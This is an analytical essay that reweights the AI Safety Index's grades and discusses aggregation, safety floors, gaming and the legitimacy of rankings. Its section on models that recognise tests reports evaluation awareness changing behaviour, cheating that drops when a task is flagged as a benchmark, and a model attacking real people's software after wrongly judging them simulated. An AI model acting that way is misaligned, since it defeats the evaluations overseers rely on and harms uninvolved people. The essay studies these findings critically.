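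A ranking can also be stable and wrong. If a company makes impressive promises about testing, governance and whistleblowing and keeps none of them, an index based on its documents will rank it highly under almost any weights. Likewise, if every safety benchmark in a model index mostly measures general capability, the benchmarks will agree and the most capable models will lead in nearly every draw of weights. A ranking may be robust because its indicators capture real differences in safety or because they share an error, and recalculating the index with other weights can't distinguish between the two.

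## Reweighting the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

The calculations below apply other weights to the Future of Life Institute's published grades in the AI Safety Index. The institute did not make these calculations, but they use its grade points: B+ is 3.3, B is 3.0, B- is 2.7, C+ is 2.3, C is 2.0, C- is 1.7, D+ is 1.3, D is 1.0, D- is 0.7 and F is 0.

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Average of letters | Published score |
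|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.55 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 1.95 | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.05 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.45 | 0.65 |
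| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.12 | 0.33 |

All nine published scores are higher than the averages of the letter grades, because the institute rounds grades down. It gave Anthropic a C+ for a score of 2.66, which is much closer to a B-. If it treats domain grades the same way, a C+ covers every score from 2.3 to just under 2.7, and an F covers everything below 0.7.

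The published overall scores limit what the domain scores behind the letter grades can be. Mistral's 0.33 means that its six domain scores add up to about 1.98. Its D- in Information Sharing accounts for less than 1 point of that, so its five Fs must total about 1 point or more.

The overall scores also make it possible to test a change in one domain's weight without knowing the other five domain scores. Suppose a domain has weight w, the other five share the rest equally, a company's published overall score is S and its score in that domain is d. Then

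new score = w × d + (1 − w) × (6S − d)/5

Only d is uncertain, and its letter keeps it within a narrow band.

### What no weights can change

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a higher letter grade than all six other companies in every domain, so no choice of weights can put Meta or any company ranked below it in the top three. Rounding can't change this, because a higher letter grade always means a higher score.

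That settles 18 of the 36 pairs of companies. In 13 of the others, one company's letter grades are at least as good in every domain and better in at least one, so the letters give no reason to expect a reversal. The hidden decimals can still produce one, as Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai show below. If the six domains were unrelated, one company would match or beat the other in every domain in only about 3% of pairs.

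The remaining five pairs are Meta with each of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and xAI with each of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. In each pair, one company ranks higher in Current Harms and the other ranks higher in at least one other domain.

The previous edition's ranking was much easier to change by reweighting. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute ranked xAI fourth with 1.17, followed by Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which came last with 0.98. Each of these five companies had a better letter grade than each of the others in at least one domain, so different weights could have reversed the order of any of the ten pairs. xAI's fall from fourth to seventh place therefore looks less dramatic. Its score dropped by nearly half, but it had led Z.ai by only 0.05 points, with an F in Current Harms.

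### First place

Anthropic has the best or joint best letter grade in every domain. In Risk Assessment, it shares a C+ with OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the institute writes that OpenAI is ahead, so a large enough weight on that domain would put OpenAI first overall.

The weight Risk Assessment would need to put OpenAI first depends on OpenAI's lead in that domain, which the institute doesn't give. The lead must be less than 0.4 points, because both companies' scores fall between 2.3 and 2.7. Anthropic's overall lead of 0.38 amounts to 2.28 points across the six domains, so its combined lead in the other five is 2.28 points plus whatever it loses in Risk Assessment. If OpenAI leads Risk Assessment by nearly 0.4, it takes first place once the domain has about 57% of the weight. If it leads by 0.1, the domain needs about 83%.

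Few people would give one domain that much weight. But someone who worries only about catastrophes might ignore several domains and split the weight between Risk Assessment and Existential Safety. Anthropic and OpenAI have matching letter grades in both domains. OpenAI is ahead in Risk Assessment and Anthropic in Existential Safety, but by unknown margins, so the published grades don't show which company should come first under this weighting. Adding Safety Frameworks as an equal third domain gives Anthropic a lead of 0.13 when the letters are converted to numbers, but differences hidden by rounding could reverse it.

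OpenAI's lead in Risk Assessment may depend on how reviewers weighted the indicators. The Future of Life Institute reports that two reviewers singled out OpenAI for covering the broadest range of risks, while another praised Anthropic's tests for scheming, misalignment and the ability to do AI research autonomously. A panel that cared more about depth on those subjects might have put Anthropic first in all six domains.

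### The middle of the table

The ranking depends most on how much weight a reader gives Current Harms. The table shows what weight on Current Harms would reverse each of the five open pairs if the other domains shared the remaining weight equally. The third column uses the published overall scores and allows for rounding. The last column uses letter values and treats every division of weight among the six domains as equally likely.

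| Published order | Weight on Current Harms that reverses it, from letters | The same, from published scores | Share of all possible weights that reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta above Z.ai | Above 44% | Above a threshold between 37% and 49% | 7% |
| Meta above Alibaba Cloud | Above 39% | Above a threshold between 38% and 50% | 10% |
| Z.ai above xAI | Below 10.5% | Below 6% at most, possibly never | 40% |
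| Alibaba Cloud above xAI | Below 3.4% | Below 6% at most, possibly never | 22% |
| xAI above DeepSeek | Above 36% | Above 29% at least, possibly never | 14% |

The reader in the opening example, who cares mostly about harm that AI does now, would rank Z.ai above Meta. To get that ranking from the whole index, they would have to give Current Harms between two and three times its present weight of 16.7%. That is a strong preference, but someone choosing a chatbot for a school might reasonably give Current Harms half the total weight, and Meta would then fall to sixth place.

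The letter grades are misleading about xAI and Z.ai because converting them to points counts Z.ai's three Fs as zeros, while its published score implies that the Fs are worth about a point or more in total. Using the letters, xAI moves ahead if Current Harms counts for less than 10.5%, a weight that a reader focused on future risks could easily choose. With the Fs corrected, xAI can't overtake Z.ai this way unless the weight falls below about 6%. Even removing the domain might not be enough, because Z.ai's average over the other five would be between 0.66 and 0.72, and xAI's between 0.64 and 0.78. Counting the Fs as zeros probably also makes the 40% in the last column too high.

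Current Harms ranks the companies differently partly because it combines safety benchmarks with the record of actual harm. Reviewers found Alibaba Cloud's benchmark results better than expected. They criticized xAI over reports that its model Grok mass-produced child sexual abuse material and undressed people in photographs. They also criticized Meta for its record on children's safety, including a $375 million jury finding.

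A reviewer who put most of the weight on benchmarks would therefore grade these companies differently from one who put it on incidents. Meta's products also reach many more people than Z.ai's, so more things can go wrong and more people can report them. Some of the gap between the two companies may reflect how many users each has rather than how carefully it protects them.

### Lower grades in the same order

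Weights can change the scores greatly without changing the ranking. The next table uses letter values throughout. In the second and third columns of scores, one domain has half the weight and each of the others has a tenth. In the last column, each domain's weight is proportional to its number of indicators.

| Company | Equal domains | Half on Existential Safety | Half on Current Harms | By number of indicators |
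|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.68 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 1.78 | 2.06 | 2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 1.57 | 1.97 | 2.10 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 1.06 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.41 | 1.09 | 0.84 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.34 | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Putting half the weight on Existential Safety lowers Anthropic's score by half a point and OpenAI's by about a third of a point, but all nine companies keep the order they had on letter values. Calculated from the published scores instead, Anthropic's score would be between 2.12 and 2.28, lowering its grade from a C+ to a C. OpenAI's would be between 1.89 and 2.05, either a C- or a low C.

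Weighting domains by their number of indicators raises every score, mainly because companies do best on average in Information Sharing, the domain with the most indicators.

These changes make no difference to a reader who wants to know which company is safest, but they matter to a legislator who wants to know whether the industry is doing well enough, because the institute grades companies against fixed standards rather than against each other. A C+ for the leader suggests the industry is doing somewhat better than a C would, and choosing between the two grades requires deciding how much existential safety should count.

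### Why Existential Safety separates so few companies

Giving Existential Safety more weight lowers the companies' scores by similar amounts because six of the nine got an F in it. When the letter grades are converted to numbers, their variance is 0.33, compared with 1.07 in Governance.

| Domain | Variance of grades | Share of the variance in overall scores | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 1.03 | 18.9% | 89% |
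| Current Harms | 0.82 | 14.6% | 67% |
| Safety Frameworks | 0.86 | 17.5% | 92% |
| Existential Safety | 0.33 | 10.7% | 90% |
| Governance | 1.07 | 19.8% | 94% |
| Information Sharing | 0.90 | 18.5% | 98% |

The third column shows each domain's share of the variance in overall scores, based on its covariance with the total, so the shares add up to 100%. Existential Safety has 16.7% of the weight but contributes only 10.7% of the variance. Even with a weight of 50%, it would contribute only about 38%.

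The last column gives each domain's influence as the squared correlation between its score and the overall score. Existential Safety looks almost as important as Governance by this measure, because the companies that lead in it also lead in the other domains. Its 90% therefore mostly reflects what the domains have in common. Current Harms has the lowest influence because it correlates least with the other domains, which is also why changing its weight can reorder companies.

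Scores for Existential Safety varied little because the panel thought that no company had a credible plan, which is bad news about the industry. Weighting the domains to contribute equally to the variance would give Existential Safety more weight, but this would only magnify the small differences between companies whose plans reviewers considered inadequate.

Switching to a geometric mean would give Existential Safety much more influence on the overall scores. The geometric mean of the letter values is 2.45 for Anthropic, 2.05 for OpenAI, 1.87 for Google DeepMind, and zero for the other six companies, because each of those six has an F in Existential Safety. Their Fs probably represent scores above zero, so the six wouldn't really tie. But a geometric mean is very sensitive to differences near zero, so their order would depend heavily on decimals that the institute doesn't publish.

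### What the letters hide

Those decimals can change which of two companies ranks higher. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai got the same letter in every domain except Governance, where Alibaba Cloud got a D- and Z.ai an F. Scores calculated from the letters therefore put Alibaba Cloud ahead under any weights that give Governance some share, but the institute's scores put Z.ai ahead by 0.88 to 0.87. Z.ai must have done slightly better in some domains where both companies got the same letter.

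A small change in the weights could reverse such a small lead. If Alibaba Cloud's Governance score is 0.7 points higher, raising that domain's weight from 16.7% to about 18% would put the company ahead.

The F band hides the most detail because it is 0.7 points wide, while the other bands in the table are 0.3 or 0.4 wide. It also contains 18 of the 54 grades. A reader who gave Existential Safety all the weight could rank the top three companies but not the other six, although the institute must have calculated scores for them.

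The institute's text and table also differ in two places. According to the text, no company exceeds a C- in Existential Safety, but the highest grade in the table is a D+. The text also lists OpenAI's overall grade as a C+, but in the table it is a C. The calculations here use the table, whose grades fit the practice of rounding down.

### What outsiders cannot test

Outsiders can test different weights between domains but not within them, because reviewers don't score individual indicators. For example, outsiders can't calculate from the published grades how Anthropic would do if military use counted for half of Current Harms, or if reviewers ignored it.

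Different reviewers might also have produced a different ranking. In Governance, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. A panel with more of the latter might have given Z.ai a D- instead of an F. The grades don't show how much the reviewers disagreed, or how many of the seven graded each domain.

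The Future of Life Institute said in its summer 2025 edition that it keeps individual grades confidential so that reviewers can be candid. This is reasonable, particularly for academics who may want to work with the companies they grade. Publishing the grades without names might not protect reviewers, because the panel is small and each member grades the subjects they know.

The institute could make a much fuller analysis possible without revealing who gave which grade:

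- Domain scores to two decimal places would remove nearly all the uncertainty in the calculations above.
- The number of reviewers in each domain and the spread of their grades would show where the panel disagreed.
- The company ranks with each reviewer left out in turn would show whether any one person decided a position. The institute should publish only ranks for this test, since anyone could work out the missing reviewer's grade from exact averages.
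- The panel's average weights for the indicators would show what each domain grade mostly measures. Reviewers could divide 100 points among a domain's indicators after grading it.

Even with all this, outsiders couldn't recalculate a domain grade under different indicator weights. To make that possible, reviewers would have to score every company on every indicator, which means 333 judgements for anyone who graded all six domains. Reviewers would also lose some of their freedom to consider how one practice undermines another. Publishing only the average of each score across reviewers would be enough for most purposes, so the individual scores could stay private.

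*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which ranks countries, already publishes a test of this kind. It compares its pillar weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 with equal weights, its grouped structure with a ranking based on indicators alone, and its arithmetic mean with a geometric one. It also reports how each country's rank changes when one indicator is left out. These choices affected a few countries, particularly in the middle of the ranking. The index's documentation says this is not a weakness, and readers who disagree can cite the published results.

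## Where AI safety differs from national development

Statisticians developed these tests for rankings of countries, and AI companies differ from countries in ways that the tests don't cover. Good health care can partly make up for low incomes in a country, but protecting users' privacy can't make up for losing control of an AI system. A company can also rewrite a policy within a week to gain points, whereas a country needs years to raise its life expectancy. Finally, an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring life expectancy.

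### Why the Human Development Index limits offsetting

The United Nations Development Programme switched the Human Development Index to a geometric mean in 2010 to limit how far a high score in one domain could offset a low score in another. It argued that the new formula captures how well rounded a country's performance is, and that an index should not let changes in any domain "go unnoticed".

In *Recasting Human Development Measures* (2018), the economist Anand replied that the geometric mean can do that. Suppose a country scores 0.5 for health, 0.4 for education and zero for income. If its health score rises to 0.8, its arithmetic mean rises from 0.3 to 0.4, but its geometric mean stays at zero. Zimbabwe came close to this in 2010, when its income per head of $176, just above the floor of $163, gave it an income score of about 0.01. Anand cites Ravallion's calculation that Zimbabwe's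 life expectancy would have had to reach 154 years for the country to match the score of the next lowest, the Democratic Republic of Congo.

Anand also objects on moral grounds. Since the change, an extra year of life expectancy has added less to the index where people are poorer or less educated, which Anand considers incompatible with everyone having the same claim to life. He recommends going back to the arithmetic mean, which also lets readers calculate how much of a country's score comes from each domain.

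The best argument for the geometric mean is that it encourages governments to work on their weakest area. Caperna's *Aggregation methods*, a training course for index builders, gives the example of a country that scores 10 for food, 8.6 for drinking water and 1.4 for sanitation. One more point for water raises its geometric mean by about 4%, while one more point for sanitation raises it by about 20%. The arithmetic mean rises by the same amount in both cases.

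Anand's moral objection also applies to AI companies. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, the teenager suffers just as much whether or not the chatbot's developer guards well against biological weapons. Yet under a geometric mean, the developer would earn fewer points for protecting that teenager if its biological safeguards were poor. For harms like these, adding up the scores seems right.

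### Five excellent scores and one failure

Suppose an uneven company scores 95 out of 100 in five domains and almost nothing in the sixth, which covers loss of control. A steady company scores 60 in all six. The table compares them under four rules, using three different values for the uneven company's lowest score.

| Rule | Uneven company, worst score 1 | Worst score 5 | Worst score 10 | Steady company |
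|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 79.3 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 44.5 | 58.2 | 65.3 | 60 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 5 | 10 | 60 |
| Floor of 40 in every domain | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The failure barely lowers the arithmetic mean, which still puts the uneven company about 20 points ahead. With the geometric mean, which looks like a compromise, the winner in this case depends on whether the worst score is above or below 6, and I doubt any reviewer could reliably tell a 5 from a 7.

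Taking the lowest score puts the steady company far ahead, but it leaves out the other five domains. A company that scored 11 for everything would beat the uneven company in all three versions. A floor avoids this because the publisher can use averages to rank the companies that pass. But it treats a 39 like a 1 and a 41 like a 95.

Caperna also describes methods that compare countries two at a time. These methods allow no offsetting, because they count only the weight of the indicators on which each country leads and ignore the size of the lead. But they don't protect against a catastrophic failure. With equal weights, the uneven company would beat the steady one by five domains to one, and the uneven company's terrible score for loss of control would count only as one lost domain.

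### When one failure should decide

Scoring every domain from 0 to 100 hides how much worse some failures are than others. A company that leaks everyone's medical records gets a zero for privacy, and one that might cause human extinction gets the same score for existential safety. If the second failure raises the risk of extinction by four percentage points, it causes 320 million deaths in expectation among people alive today. A publisher could account for this difference by giving existential safety nearly all the weight, but then the other scores would hardly matter. With a minimum required score for existential safety, a company has to control that risk first, and its other scores still count once it has.

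Multiplying scores makes more sense for AI safety than for health and income, because extinction is irreversible and would also destroy whatever good a company had done elsewhere. After a data leak, by contrast, a company can pay damages and fix the fault, and the next edition of an index can record the improvement. But the multiplier would be the chance of survival, not the grade. If an F meant a 95% chance of avoiding disaster and an A meant 99%, an F should lower the total by about 4% compared with an A, whereas a geometric mean that scores an F as zero would lower it to zero.

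Whether one safeguard can offset another also depends on how they are arranged. Suppose an attacker has to get past three independent safeguards that each stop 90% of attacks, so one attack in a thousand succeeds. If one safeguard breaks, one in a hundred succeeds, but strengthening another to stop 99% of attacks restores the original protection. If the three safeguards instead guard separate routes to disaster and one breaks, improving the others does not protect the route it guarded.

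Only some indicators in the AI Safety Index can reasonably offset one another. Internal monitoring and outside testing can both catch the same dangerous model, so a strong score on one can partly make up for a weak score on the other. This is harder to justify for privacy protection and tests for dangerous capabilities, which address different harms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, and an index could likewise set minimum scores for irreversible harms and average the rest.

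One failure shouldn't decide the result when the measurement is noisy or the item is minor. If a good company has a 10% chance of missing each of six floors through bad luck, it has a 47% chance of missing at least one. With a floor for each of the 37 indicators, it would fail 53% of the time even if the chance of error on each were only 2%. Few people would want a company to fail the whole index because it doesn't watermark its images. A publisher should therefore set very few floors.

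On the Future of Life Institute's current grades, six of the nine companies would fail if the minimum grade in Existential Safety were D-, and all nine would fail if it were C. A legislator might find a pass-or-fail result more useful than the ranking, but someone choosing a chatbot today would still want to know which company is least bad, so it makes sense to publish both. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI announced a ranking of models' safeguards together with a minimum standard.

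Setting such a standard is difficult. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. A publisher can also avoid offsetting by reporting two scores separately. On its FORTRESS leaderboard, Scale Labs ranks models by how readily they produce harmful content and shows in brackets how often they refuse harmless requests. Answering harmless requests can't offset harmful answers in that ranking, but a model that refused everything would rank first.

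### Reforming for the ranking

The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company, and governments tried to climb it. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered Russia's government to raise the country from 120th place to 20th by 2018. A target like this can lead to useful reforms, such as faster company registration, but it can also lead governments to sacrifice whatever the index leaves out. In *A Landmark Victory*, the Oakland Institute accuses the ranking of pushing governments to dismantle labour rights and environmental safeguards. The institute was celebrating the end of an index it opposed, and establishing its claim would require knowing what those governments would have done without a ranking, but the incentive it describes was real.

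Some of the adapting to the Doing Business index happened inside the World Bank, and better weights would not have prevented it. The World Bank (2021) ended the index in September 2021 after finding irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions. The law firm WilmerHale investigated and found problems in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan, according to NorvanReports' *World Bank Group to discontinue 'Doing Business' report*. Conversable Economist's *The World Bank Kills Its Doing Business Report* (2021) summarises the findings as showing that insiders under pressure from a national government pushed the researchers to change their results, and the researchers did.

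AI developers adapt to rankings too. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the chatbot answers they prefer. Meta had tuned the entry for conversation, and it came second, but Meta released a different version to the public. LMArena, now called Arena, measures popularity, not safety, but the Future of Life Institute uses it to help decide which companies to grade.

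Safety indices include some targets that are easier to meet than those in national development indices. Four of the ten Information Sharing indicators record whether a company has submitted a report, answered a survey, signed a code or endorsed a statement. A company can do most of these without changing how it builds or tests its models.

The publisher of a safety index also hopes that companies will adapt to it. A company that starts paying outsiders to find flaws only because it wants a better grade will still learn about the flaws. But an indicator should keep tracking safety once every company is trying to score well on it. Payments for reported flaws would probably still track safety under those conditions, while signatures probably wouldn't.

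So far, the AI Safety Index seems to have fairly little influence on companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds, although the institute's reviewers marked them down for it. xAI answered the survey for earlier editions but not for this one. Companies may adapt more if customers, insurers or governments start using the grades.

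### Publishing the weights but not the questions

Published weights help companies find the points that are easiest to earn, but keeping the weights secret would do little to stop gaming. Suppose a company could gain two points by writing a policy in a week, or three by spending a year on a controlled trial of whether its model helps people make weapons. A company that only wanted points would write the policy. It would probably do the same if the weights were secret, since it could see both indicators and guess roughly what each was worth. Secret weights would also prevent readers from checking the calculation or noticing that the publisher had changed the weights after seeing the scores.

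Secrecy is more useful for the tests. Scale Labs publishes part of its FORTRESS dataset and keeps other prompts private so that developers can't train their models on all of them. The publisher of a company index could similarly announce the weights in advance but not which claims it will check. If a false claim earns 10 points and the publisher checks one claim in five, a company gains on average by lying unless it loses more than 40 points when caught. If the publisher checks half the claims, the loss only has to be more than 10 points.

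Changing the indicators between editions also makes gaming harder, but it makes scores harder to compare over time, as happened with Stanford's transparency index. Limiting how far high scores can offset low ones can discourage gaming without causing that problem. In Caperna's example, the government gains most by fixing its sanitation. A company with one neglected domain would likewise gain most by improving it, even if points are easier to earn elsewhere.

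### What companies choose to reveal

Publishers of AI safety indices can rarely check companies' claims, because the companies control the evidence. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that a company with poor practices is hard to distinguish from one that discloses little about its practices. For instance, it can't grade companies' spending on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. It also warns that it probably understates current harms because it relies on benchmarks and documented incidents.

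Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and they hold the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with rank, the chance of this would be 1 in 126. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but a company that answers also gives the reviewers evidence they lack for companies that don't, and it scores higher on the indicator for answering. Z.ai, which answered, is only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't, so the survey alone could account for their order.

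National statistics have faults too. Many poor countries lack complete death records, so demographers have to estimate life expectancy. But the Human Development Index doesn't rely on each government's own description of how healthy its people are. For an index that does rely on self-descriptions, better evidence may improve the ranking more than better weights would.

### Models that recognise tests

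Model indices don't depend on companies' descriptions, but they are accurate only if models behave in tests as they do in use. According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening.

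A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gives little or no estimate of the size or even the direction of the effect on the model's behaviour.

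*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety evaluations with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, although one would expect models to behave better when they think someone is watching. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured improved its results substantially, and giving it a false objective made them worse.

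An experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fits this explanation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying it belonged to a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The line therefore widened the gap between the two models from 23 to 46 percentage points. However, the line hinted at the test's objective as well as revealing that it was a test. The experiment also covered only one task and took a couple of days, so the exact figures may not hold up.

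A ranking can still be valid if all models recognise tests equally often and react in the same way, but they don't seem to. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models do. The models include Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). Comparisons of Chinese and American models made before that change may therefore be biased in a way that later ones aren't.

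Even the people who run AI safety tests can disagree about what good results mean. Anthropic and AISI both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew about the test.

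Bad results are harder to dismiss in AI safety. During an AISI evaluation, Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated, and it often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model believes it is in a simulation. This seems right for serious attacks, since the model made the same mistake when the people were real. It is less clear for ordinary failures, which OpenAI's comparison found to be more common in tests than in use.

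### A lower weight or a wider range

A publisher who distrusts the evidence for a domain has a statistical argument for giving it less weight. Suppose current harms and loss of control matter equally, but the publisher can measure current harms precisely and loss of control only roughly. Company A scores 80 on current harms and 40 on loss of control, and company B scores 60 and 70, so B leads by 65 to 60 overall. If half of the variance in the loss-of-control scores is random error, the best estimate of each company's true score is halfway between its measured score and the average of 55. The loss-of-control estimates are then 47.5 for A and 62.5 for B, which puts A ahead overall by 63.75 to 61.25. Halving the weight on loss of control relative to current harms would also put A ahead.

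But A's new lead is uncertain. If the true scores and the errors both have a standard deviation of 15, the chance that A is really ahead is about 63%. Readers can see this uncertainty if the index gives a range for each company, but not if it gives only the new ranking.

Lowering a domain's weight could also let companies make it count for less by disclosing less about it. Moving scores towards the average could reward nondisclosure too, since a company that deserves a 20 and publishes nothing would get a 55. Neither method corrects for test recognition, which isn't random error because it may push a model's results up or down by an unknown amount.

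It is therefore better to let the weight reflect only how much a domain matters and to report weak evidence as a wider range of scores. Where a floor protects against an irreversible harm, the publisher can require the whole range to lie above the floor. With a floor of 40, a company with a range of 42 to 50 would pass, but one with a range of 35 to 65 would fail, even though its midpoint is higher. The second company could pass by giving outsiders enough access to narrow its range. If the uncertainty comes from the publisher's own tests, the publisher should repeat or improve them before failing a company.

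## What makes a public ranking legitimate

A public ranking is legitimate if people who disagree with its weights can still reasonably rely on it, much as voters on the losing side can accept an election result without changing their minds about the candidates. When a publisher fails a company for falling below a safety floor, people who would have set the floor elsewhere will object. Better measurements won't answer their objection, because they are questioning the publisher's right to decide where the floor goes.

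A public ranking can be accurate, popular or legally binding without being legitimate. A publisher may measure every company perfectly and then combine the measurements with weights it cannot defend. Readers may like a ranking only because it puts their favourite company first. A law could require hospitals to buy AI models only from the top three companies in an index, and hospitals would have to obey even if nobody could give a reason for the weights.

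The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, distinguished two sources of legitimacy, which are giving the people affected a say in the decision and producing results that serve them well. Vivien Schmidt later added the quality of the procedure, which includes openness, accountability and freedom from corruption. In Schmidt's view, participation and results can partly make up for each other. Good procedure can't replace either, but bad procedure can discredit both, as happened with the World Bank's Doing Business index when irregularities in its data came out.

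The public has had no part in choosing the weights in AI safety indices, so participation gives the indices little legitimacy. Results don't yet give them much either, because it is too early to tell whether companies with better grades go on to cause less harm. For now, the indices' legitimacy depends mostly on procedure.

### Do publishers owe anyone a justification?

One argument that they do has three premises:

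1. An influential ranking gives its publisher power over other people.
2. Anyone with power over others owes them a justification for how they use it.
3. Weights express values on which those people disagree.

If all three premises are true, the publisher of an influential ranking owes the people it affects a justification for its weights. The first premise is a factual claim, and the evidence for it is better for countries and law schools than for AI companies.

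In *Politics by Number* (2015), Kelley and Simmons studied the annual report in which the United States grades other countries' efforts against human trafficking. Countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them, and also once the United States put them on a watch list. Kelley and Simmons write that a bad grade can give domestic campaigners an argument, embarrass the officials responsible, or lead investors and other governments to react. These effects depend more on the publisher's credibility than on its money or force. However, the trafficking report does not isolate the effect of the grades, because the United States can also withhold aid from countries at the bottom.

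U.S. News & World Report had no such leverage over American law schools, but they still changed their behaviour to suit its ranking. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that schools shifted scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores. Some also moved students with lower scores into part-time programmes, which the magazine left out of its calculation. The weight on test scores therefore affected whether people could afford to study law, even if they had never looked at the ranking.

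Rankings can also fail or backfire. Efrat and Yair (2022), in *International rankings and public opinion*, surveyed 1,135 Israelis about the same trafficking report, which had just moved Israel from the top tier to the second. Support for stronger action changed little among people told about this, but fell by 9 percentage points among those falsely told that Israel had dropped to the bottom tier, probably because they took it as an insult. Yet when the report did put Israel in the bottom tier in 2001, officials were alarmed and greatly increased their efforts. A ranking may therefore influence the people who must answer for a grade without persuading anyone else.

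### Whether AI companies respond

The best evidence that an index has changed AI companies' behaviour comes from Stanford's transparency index. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of relying on what was already public. Wan and colleagues report that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, and that some set up internal processes to do so. The average score rose from 37 to 58.

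The improvement didn't last. By 2025 Mistral had lost 37 points and Meta 29, though stricter questions account for part of the decline. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked near the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, the index can embarrass companies somewhat without improving them much.

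The evidence for the AI Safety Index is weaker, and most of it comes from its publisher, the Future of Life Institute. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Kulp (2025) reports in *It's 'kind of jarring'* that Tegmark cited Google's greater openness about its whistleblowing policy as an example of progress.

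Tegmark also takes companies' answers to the survey as a sign that they care. The institute's announcement of the previous edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), called the participation of five companies a "win for transparency". Five companies also answered in 2026, with Meta in place of xAI. Companies earn credit in the index for answering, so their participation shows that they pay attention to their grades, but it is weak evidence that they have become safer.

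Investors seem to prefer specific findings to overall grades. A shareholder proposal in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* asks the company's board to oversee AI risks formally. It cites practices at companies such as Microsoft and Cisco and the settlement of a lawsuit, but no safety index. Another proposal, described in Open MIC's *AI and Misinformation* (2026), cites research that found Google's AI search summaries make false claims nearly 17% of the time. Two proposals at one company can't show what investors in general do, but an error rate is more useful than an overall grade to a shareholder who wants to prove that a risk is material.

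AI safety indices therefore have some power, though much less than the law school ranking had.

### What needs justifying, and to whom

The second premise, that power needs justification, is too broad. A newspaper that reveals a hidden safety failure may cost a company billions, yet it owes the company only accuracy and a fair chance to comment. The same is true of an index publisher that reports which companies have a whistleblowing policy. But when the publisher decides how much a whistleblowing policy counts compared with a watermark, it does more than report facts, and it needs to justify that decision.

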